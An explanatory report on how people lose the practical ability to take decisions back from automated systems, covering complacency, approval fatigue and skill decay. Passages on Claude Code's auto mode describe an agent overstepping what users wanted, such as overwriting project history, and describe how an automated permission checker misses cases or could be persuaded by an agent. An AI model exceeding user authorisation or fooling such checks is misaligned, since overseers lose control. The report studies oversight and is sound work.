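# How people lose the ability to take back decisions from automated systems, and why they accept it

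## What it takes to take a decision back

Automated decision-making is the use of machines or software to make choices that people or institutions used to make. Lenders use it to approve credit, internet platforms to moderate posts, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check for fraud. AI agents, programs built on large language models that carry out many steps without a person directing each one, have extended it to programming and office work. Delegation means letting such a system make or carry out a decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as an allocation of tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Anyone who wants to take the decision back has to recover those along with the work.

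People mostly delegate decisions on the understanding that they can change their minds later. Over the years that can stop being true for ordinary reasons: staff stop checking, skills fade, old equipment disappears, events speed up, and the person with the final say finds that authority hard to use. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to step in. All of this can happen with machines that switch off as soon as someone presses the button, so it is a different problem from an AI system that resists shutdown.

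### The right to overrule and the ability to do it

Laws and company rules usually grant nominal control, the formal right to overrule a system, whether or not anyone could use that right. But to take back control, people must stop, overrule or replace the system and then reach an acceptable decision without it. A manager who may reject any of a hiring program's rankings has nominal control over hiring. If she has four hundred applications, no notes of her own and one hour, she could not rank the applicants herself, so her right to reject the program's rankings is of little use.

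The European Union's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or reverse them where necessary. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically do these things at each decision point, and that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Their position paper draws on earlier research to argue mainly that the way companies now build and deploy AI agents wears down the attention, judgment and skill that overseers need.

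### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement have a long history in the debate over weapons. The "loop" is the control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. The same terms are applied to civilian systems. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, gives industrial robots as an example of people on the loop, and collision detection as an example of people out of the loop because they react too slowly to help.

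Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture of being "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. A person in the loop works as a gate, since no decision comes out without her contribution, while a person on the loop works as a switch that can divert a system running by default. The two can look almost the same from outside. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

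The same person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she objects, and brakes in an emergency before she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routes, and out of the loop for braking, though she may be able to adjust the braking settings beforehand. The timing of a review also matters, because someone who reads the logs every Friday can correct next week's decisions but not last week's.

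These terms describe a person's position, which does little to guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but oversees nothing. They therefore think a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. Human Rights Watch had already counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous in 2012 if the supervision was too limited to matter.

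In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human". A defence case was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviews record expectations and can't show how fast the change will come. But the plan is for people to step back once the system is trusted, which is also when they begin to lose practice.

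### What being in control means

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writing on loss of control seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which needs no action, or a fair lottery, which no one can win reliably. The definition concerns what people can achieve and leaves open whether they command any particular machine. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so still goes hungry.

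An entity sets a goal, and a system is what it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company or a looser group such as a research community. One example of a system is a thermostat with a heater, which keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C. Taking a decision back from a system has four requirements.

To take a decision back, a person or institution must be able to set goals and change them. Somebody in the building chooses to set the thermostat to 20°C, and that person must be able to choose again when the room changes use. An institution can lose this ability when it has spent so much on a system built around one goal that it no longer wants to bear the cost of changing it.

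The system needs a working control loop. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the target, turns the heater on or off, and reads again. Control fails if any stage fails, such as when the sensor is in direct sunlight, the rule for when to heat is wrong, or the heater does not respond. The part that decides also needs a good enough model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will do.

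The next requirement is variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. His law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a system's range of responses must match the range of disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard. Variety also includes speed, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however strong the heater. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will do in practice). If the owner has capped a powerful heater to save fuel, the room still goes cold in the blizzard.

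The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goal of the whole. This becomes an issue when other people run parts of the system, and hardly arises with a thermostat alone. For example, if the owner pays a contractor by the amount of fuel saved, the contractor has a reason to keep the heater low.

In the same paper, *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some system available for which the answer is yes. Switching off a machine removes one such system, so the entity then keeps control of *g* only if it has another system, *s*′, for which *f*(*g*, *s*′) is also yes.

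On this account, delegating a task does not by itself mean losing control. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Whether control is lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A hospital can give up control of individual bed assignments and gain more control over waiting times. People can also lose control without the machine gaining any, because a disruption can leave everyone with less. At the level of humanity, the account links loss of control to gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humanity could lose its influence over its economy, culture and states through many small replacements of people by AI.

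The definition's obvious weakness is its breadth. It counts a missed train as a loss of control, which the authors accept, and they leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to be defined in each context. The definition alone is therefore not enough to identify which losses are grave, but it is useful because it directs attention to everything an institution would need after the machine has stopped.

### Five conditions

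The four requirements lead to five practical conditions when an automated system already makes the decision. The list was arranged for this report, and Chin and colleagues do not give it in this form.

1. Someone must notice that something is wrong.
2. Someone must know how to do the task.
3. A fallback must exist, meaning people, procedures and equipment that can do the work, at a bearable cost.
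4. There must be enough time to change over.
5. Someone must have authority that he or she can use.

To take a decision back, people have to notice what the automated system is doing, which is the sensing stage of the control loop applied to the system itself. They also have to know how to make the decision themselves, which is the deciding stage and depends on a model of the surroundings. They need a fallback, the second system *s*′, with enough variety, or range of possible responses, to handle bad days as well as good ones. They need time, because the hours available limit which responses they can use. Finally, they need usable authority, which means that they have the power to reset goals, are willing to do what they are able to do, and have the cooperation of everyone else involved.

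The conditions can partly make up for one another. With enough time, staff can relearn a lost skill, and with enough money, a hospital can hire people who have it. But if one condition fails completely, it can make the others useless. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea ran a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that, according to the company's internal investigation, came from a generative AI tool. Chin and colleagues write that seven people took part in a four-stage approval, that some signed without opening the attachments, and that a colleague reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The approvers had the right to stop the campaign, but none of them had noticed a reason to.

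### A hospital that lets software assign its beds

In a hypothetical hospital, experienced nurses in the bed office decided for years which patient went where. They telephoned the wards, walked round twice a day and kept a whiteboard. Then the hospital bought software that assigned every bed using admissions, test results and expected discharge times. It worked well, and patients waited less in the emergency department. Three years later, an update to the laboratory's computers changed the code for a contagious gut infection, and the software began putting infected patients in shared bays.

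The managers' dashboard shows waiting times, which stay short. The infections appear two weeks later in a separate report, broken down by ward, and somebody has to connect them to the bed assignments. When nurses assigned the beds, they knew about the infection and could have caught the mistake immediately.

Even if a ward nurse does make the connection, placing several hundred patients by hand takes knowledge that no manual contains, such as which ward can manage a confused patient at night, which doctor's discharges always slip to the evening, and which two bays share a bathroom. Some of the old bed office staff have retired, the others have not done the job for three years, and the newer staff have never done it.

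A skilled nurse would still need tools, information and a place to work, but the whiteboard is gone, the wards no longer phone in their numbers, and the bed office is now a storeroom. The hospital could improvise for two days by taking nurses off the wards and postponing planned operations, but perhaps not for two months.

Meanwhile, ambulances keep arriving. If staff need six hours to work out which beds are free, and the emergency department fills up in three, the changeover fails even if everyone is competent. If the fault did its damage more slowly, staff could change over one ward at a time.

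The night coordinator has an override button beside every bed assignment, but she must give a written reason each time she uses it, and her managers treat frequent overrides as poor performance. Although she is formally in charge of the beds, she can move only one patient at a time and expects to have to justify each move the next morning. Only the supplier can change the assignment rule for the whole hospital.

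An off switch alone would not meet any of the five conditions. Someone would still have to notice that infected patients are in the wrong bays and know how to place them. The hospital would still have to staff a bed office, hold back the ambulances and protect the coordinator who pressed the switch. Once she pressed it, the hospital would have no way to assign beds to new patients. Stopping a machine that is safe when still, such as a factory robot, may prevent the harm, but someone has to see the danger in time and feel free to press the button, and the factory's work still has to be done.

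### Degrees of reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how much of the old ability an institution can restore, how soon, and with how much expense and disruption. In the first month after the purchase, the hospital's bed office could have resumed its work overnight with some paid overtime. After three years, the hospital might manage a rough version within a week, with cancelled operations and more mistakes than before. After ten, it might have to recruit and train a new office while the software kept running.

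Taking decisions back from a system is different from undoing a single decision. Tomašev and colleagues use "reversibility" for the degree to which anyone can undo the effects of a task, and they contrast drafting an email with sending one, or flagging a database entry with deleting the database. An institution may be able to do one without the other. A hospital can move a patient to another bed in ten minutes and still be unable to assign beds without its software. A firm can take trading back from a program this afternoon but never recover the money it lost in this morning's trades.

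Chin and colleagues draw a similar line between failures that a larger system absorbs and failures that spread upward. They note that the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Their example of a partly reversed decision is the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The company shrank its workforce, and the quality of service fell, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and began to hire again. Klarna could do this because it could still find people able to do the work, but it had to pay to rebuild what it had let go.

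They advise organisations to give an AI system more responsibility in small, reversible steps, to roll it back to the last useful step if it does worse than what it replaced, and to keep a fallback plan throughout. This advice is sensible, but it depends on two conditions that delegation tends to weaken. Someone has to compare the system closely enough with the old way of working to notice when it does worse. The previous step also has to still exist, and the hospital's bed office, for example, closed during the years when the software was doing well.

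## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

Someone has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can take a decision back from an automated system. Long before language models existed, psychologists were studying why people stop checking such systems, often with pilots. They describe two problems. Automation complacency is watching an automated system less closely than its possible failures call for, usually because it has worked well. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act without it, when other available information shows that doing so is wrong.

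Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes a drug because the software suggests it, even though the patient's notes record an allergy. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning, even though she had the information needed to notice it.

### Attention in the cockpit

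Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine checked for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people detected the routine's failures far less often when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

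The constant condition included a routine that was constantly poor, so a good record cannot be the whole explanation. Steadiness seems to matter too. Participants were able to spot the failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed them when they had other work to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias depend on similar processes of attention. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. Flying and fuel management suffer at once if the pilot neglects them, while the automated task seems to need no supervision. Automation bias can occur when a recommendation gives a busy person a reason to stop gathering information, so that an allergy recorded in a patient's notes can go unread.

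The same review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and the bias affected teams as well as individuals. The attention account makes the findings about experts less surprising, because an expert's better knowledge of faults helps only when she is looking, and she has usually seen the system succeed more often than a beginner has. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. In an analysis of 143 aviation incidents that she also reports, pilots most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. Her example is the 1972 crash near Miami of an Eastern Air Lines jet that lost height while its crew were busy with a landing-gear light.

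### When it makes sense to stop checking

Attention is limited, so a person who stops checking may be making a sensible choice. Suppose that a system fails at a rate *p* per action, that each failure causes a loss *L*, and that a check costs *c* in time and effort. In the simplest model, the person checks when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a failure loses $100 and checking an action costs $1. A new system that fails once in every 20 actions loses an average of $5 per action, so it is worth checking. If its makers improve it until it fails once in 500, the average loss falls to $0.20 per action, and a check costs more than it saves on average.

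Suppose a check catches 90% of failures. While the person was still checking the new system, the expected harm from failures she missed was 0.5 per action. After the system improved and she stopped checking, the expected harm was 0.2 per action. The work became safer, even though measuring oversight by the amount of checking would show a decline.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were also less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

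In the model, checking becomes well worthwhile again if the system can also cause a rare loss far larger than anything the person has seen. For example, if each action also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 100,000, such as the deletion of a company's only customer records, the expected loss of every action rises by 10.

| System | Expected loss per action, unchecked | Expected loss if checked | Expected loss plus cost of check |
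|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 in 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fails 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Fails 1 in 500, with a rare large loss | 10.2 | 1.02 | 2.02 |

Someone who has supervised 500 actions has about a 95% chance of never having seen the large loss. After 5,000 actions, the chance is still about 61%. A supervisor who hasn't seen it would estimate the expected loss from experience at 0.2 and stop checking, but the true figure is about fifty times higher.

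People can also misjudge a system from experience because they count only the failures they notice. Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and sometimes had a defect that the tests missed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the tests failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. Once a person stops checking, she no longer notices any silent failures, so a system can seem to improve while it gets worse. The managers in the hospital example were in this position because their dashboard showed only waiting times.

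Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. If an employee would suffer only a tenth of the damage, her average loss from the system that fails once in 20 actions is 0.5 per action. She then has no selfish reason to spend 1 on a check, although her employer still does.

### Approving commands by the hundred

Software developers now decide many times a day whether to check what an automated system is about to do. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a developer's computer, and by default it originally asked permission first. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic engineer John Hughes writes that these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

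According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone does not show carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But plans arrive less often than commands and are easier to read. They also concern what the user wants, so some rejections are probably about preferences more than danger.

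To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, since only the text had changed.

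Just 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. If either could have vetoed a command, they would have stopped 943 in total, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share stopped by little more than half a percentage point.

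This is a company's study of its own product, and the setting probably made the human result worse. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and the checking model predicts that people with little to lose will check little. A developer working on her own company's database might do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people over a session. But the testers rejected only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, so people could do much better and still approve most of them. The decline over a session also resembles the one in the flight simulator.

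Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic then made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt, and the check blocks risky ones. The change is also commercially attractive, since the company reports that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more code changes.

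Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These people went from no check to an automated one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who accept everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The prompts can also be hard to judge. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

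*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. Even hundreds of approvals therefore don't necessarily show that someone wants the system to decide for her.

Data from outside Anthropic show a similar drift but do not establish its cause. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across all reviewers, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

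Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting as closely as before. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would find fewer faults. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Their data show that people approve more with experience, but Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention because the correct answer was known.

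### Do experienced users supervise better?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, gives a more encouraging picture. Its researchers analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's products. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) The researchers think experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and that the interruptions suggest "some form of active monitoring".

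This reading is plausible, and it fits Baum and Laux's point about people who approve things without really checking them. A developer who doesn't approve each action, but reads the output, runs the tests and stops the agent when it goes wrong, may well catch more mistakes than one who clicks through every prompt.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is her only way to stop it, so the rate would rise even if she were no more watchful. The researchers add that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users also interrupted for many reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Technical context or corrections accounted for 32% of interruptions, but in 17% Claude was slow,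 stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had already received enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

That last figure is not alarming by itself, because most turns may need no intervention. Settling the matter would require knowing what share of serious errors watching users catch. This cannot be worked out from an interruption rate, because nobody records the interruptions that should have happened but did not. The August experiment measured this share for people who approve commands one by one. Until someone does the same for people who watch and interrupt, the February data show only that oversight changes form with experience, not that it improves. Software is also a favourable case, as the researchers note, because developers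 can test the results before releasing them.

### A machine to check the machine

If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and a machine catches 89%, the human check is hard to defend as a filter. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check's performance also stayed flat however long the session ran. But people used to decide whether a command could run, so giving that decision to a machine is a second delegation, and someone still has to notice when the checker is wrong.

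When Hughes and his colleagues tested the automated checker on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses they examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows best what she meant, but the automated check spares her from being asked. Hughes writes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

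The checker's designers anticipated that an agent might persuade it to approve an action, so they hide the agent's explanations from it and show it only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker with attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate across the full set of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. A machine reviewer may also rely too heavily on another machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests this possibility with language models that look for security flaws using the output of a conventional scanning program.

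The second delegation also makes it harder for people to keep paying attention. Suppose one action in 500 is dangerous and the checker blocks 89% of those. A dangerous action then gets through about once in 4,500 actions. A user could work for months without meeting one, and under the checking model she would have even less reason to look than before. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but by then the user may not have been following the work.

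So an automated checker can reduce harm and still leave people less able to notice when it fails. People would regain some oversight if they used the time it saves to examine plans and irreversible steps, or if someone regularly tested the checker with known dangers, as Apollo did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several such arrangements, including review of plans before execution and flags on irreversible actions. If people instead use the saved time to delegate more work, the checker replaces their oversight.

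### Remedies

Since people become complacent about a system whose failures they rarely see, one remedy is to show them failures. The 1993 experiment suggests this could help, because people noticed more when the automation's reliability kept changing. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested it as training in a laboratory experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial plant. Those who had experienced failures of a decision aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that practice and instructions are not enough, since people who practice with a reliable system mostly see it work. An institution could also plant harmless faults in everyday work, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and record how many its staff catch.

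Other proposals try to keep people attentive by changing how work is organised. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals. These ideas are easy to try, but neither paper includes a test of them.

A different approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an online experiment in which 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: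 they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People who had no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did no better with the forcing designs than when they saw the advice at once. The three designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than the other two.

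Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who were also the ones who liked them less. A software company has little reason to add a step that annoys its customers and leaves their average results unchanged. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such designs only where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, which requires predicting when the AI is likely to be wrong.

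Deciding first is also hard with agents that carry out hundreds of steps. If a developer worked out each command before seeing the agent's version, she would be doing most of the work she had delegated. She could do it for a few important decisions, if she still knew how to make them herself.

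## How the skill to take over fades

People stay able to do a task by practicing it, and automation removes most of that practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the consequences in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aviation.

She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator still has to do the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. As a result, the machine handles the routine cases and leaves the rare, difficult ones to the operator.

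Difficult cases call for skills that the operator used to maintain through routine work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. She may not be able to tell whether the fault or her own handling is causing the problem she sees. Her knowledge fades as well, since people recall best what they use often. And she usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

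### A thousand cases a year

Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases a year, of which 980 are routine and 20 are hard. She fails on 1% of the routine cases and 10% of the hard ones. Her employer then automates the routine cases, and the machine fails on only 0.2% of them. The operator now gets only the hard cases, about one every two and a half weeks. Without the routine work to keep her in practice, her failure rate on hard cases rises to 30%.

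| | Routine failures per year | Hard failures per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 9.8 | 2 | 11.8 |
| After automation, if her skill had lasted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After automation, with her skill faded | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The employer still has fewer failures than before, so it may never notice that the reduction would have been about twice as large if her skill hadn't faded.

The table's figures also apply only while the machine keeps running. If it stops for a week, the operator has to handle about 19 cases, nearly as many as she now sees in a year. Most are routine cases that she no longer practises. At the current rate, a colleague hired after the automation would need 50 years to work through 1,000 cases.

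These numbers are invented. The rise from 10% to 30% matters most, and researchers have looked for a real equivalent among pilots and doctors.

### Skills that decay

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers varied how much of the automation each pilot could use.

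The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they flew the arrival by hand using the basic instruments, they left their course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds. With the autopilot on, they never left their course and missed 4 speeds, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they sometimes practised with all these aids switched off.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate with charts and radio beacons instead of the flight computer, seven misjudged the point where a pilot must break off a landing if the runway is not in sight. Three went below the minimum permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

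The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. When the airspeed readings were false, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that had found the same split. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned hand and eye skills, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations. In the control loop, skill at the acting stage fades less than skill at the deciding stage. If a pilot can still fly smoothly by hand, she and her employer may therefore be too confident that she could take over.

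The 2014 study tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so it could not measure decay directly. But all 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation early in their careers, and none said they still practised it. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, especially given the 1971 result.

A more recent test involves AI in colonoscopy. The doctor, an endoscopist, guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. The researchers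 compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Other factors may explain some or all of that fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which could happen if those high rates had been partly luck. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, though that difference could be chance. If the difference is real, either relying on the AI lowered detection by more than its help raised it, or the patients and the workload had changed.

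Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Budzyń and two co-authors later called their study hypothesis-generating in a reply to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the study.

Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors grew less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. That would be a problem of attention more than lost ability, and it might pass quickly.

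A Norwegian trial fits this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

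Their result has a wide margin of error, so it does not rule out a moderate lasting loss. The AI also did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year Japanese study of 53 endoscopists. In examinations without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates showed no significant change.

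In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal, his term for results from single studies or designs open to confounding. That seems right. Experienced doctors may put in less effort while they have AI, but there is little evidence so far that they permanently lose the ability to work without it. The evidence for actual loss of skill is stronger for pilots, who had gone much longer without practice.

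### Skills never learned

An institution can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, because the people who have it retire and their successors never learn it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that no one could expect later generations to have those skills. She doubted that classroom teaching would supply them, because people understand and remember little of what they have never used.

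*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In one, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 and could get the answer just by asking, while the others had no help. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and compared the two groups on the last three problems.

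People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

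Liu and colleagues corrected this by repeating the experiment with a final sample of 585 people, selected using a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the assistant skipped more questions and answered 76% correctly, against 89% for the others.

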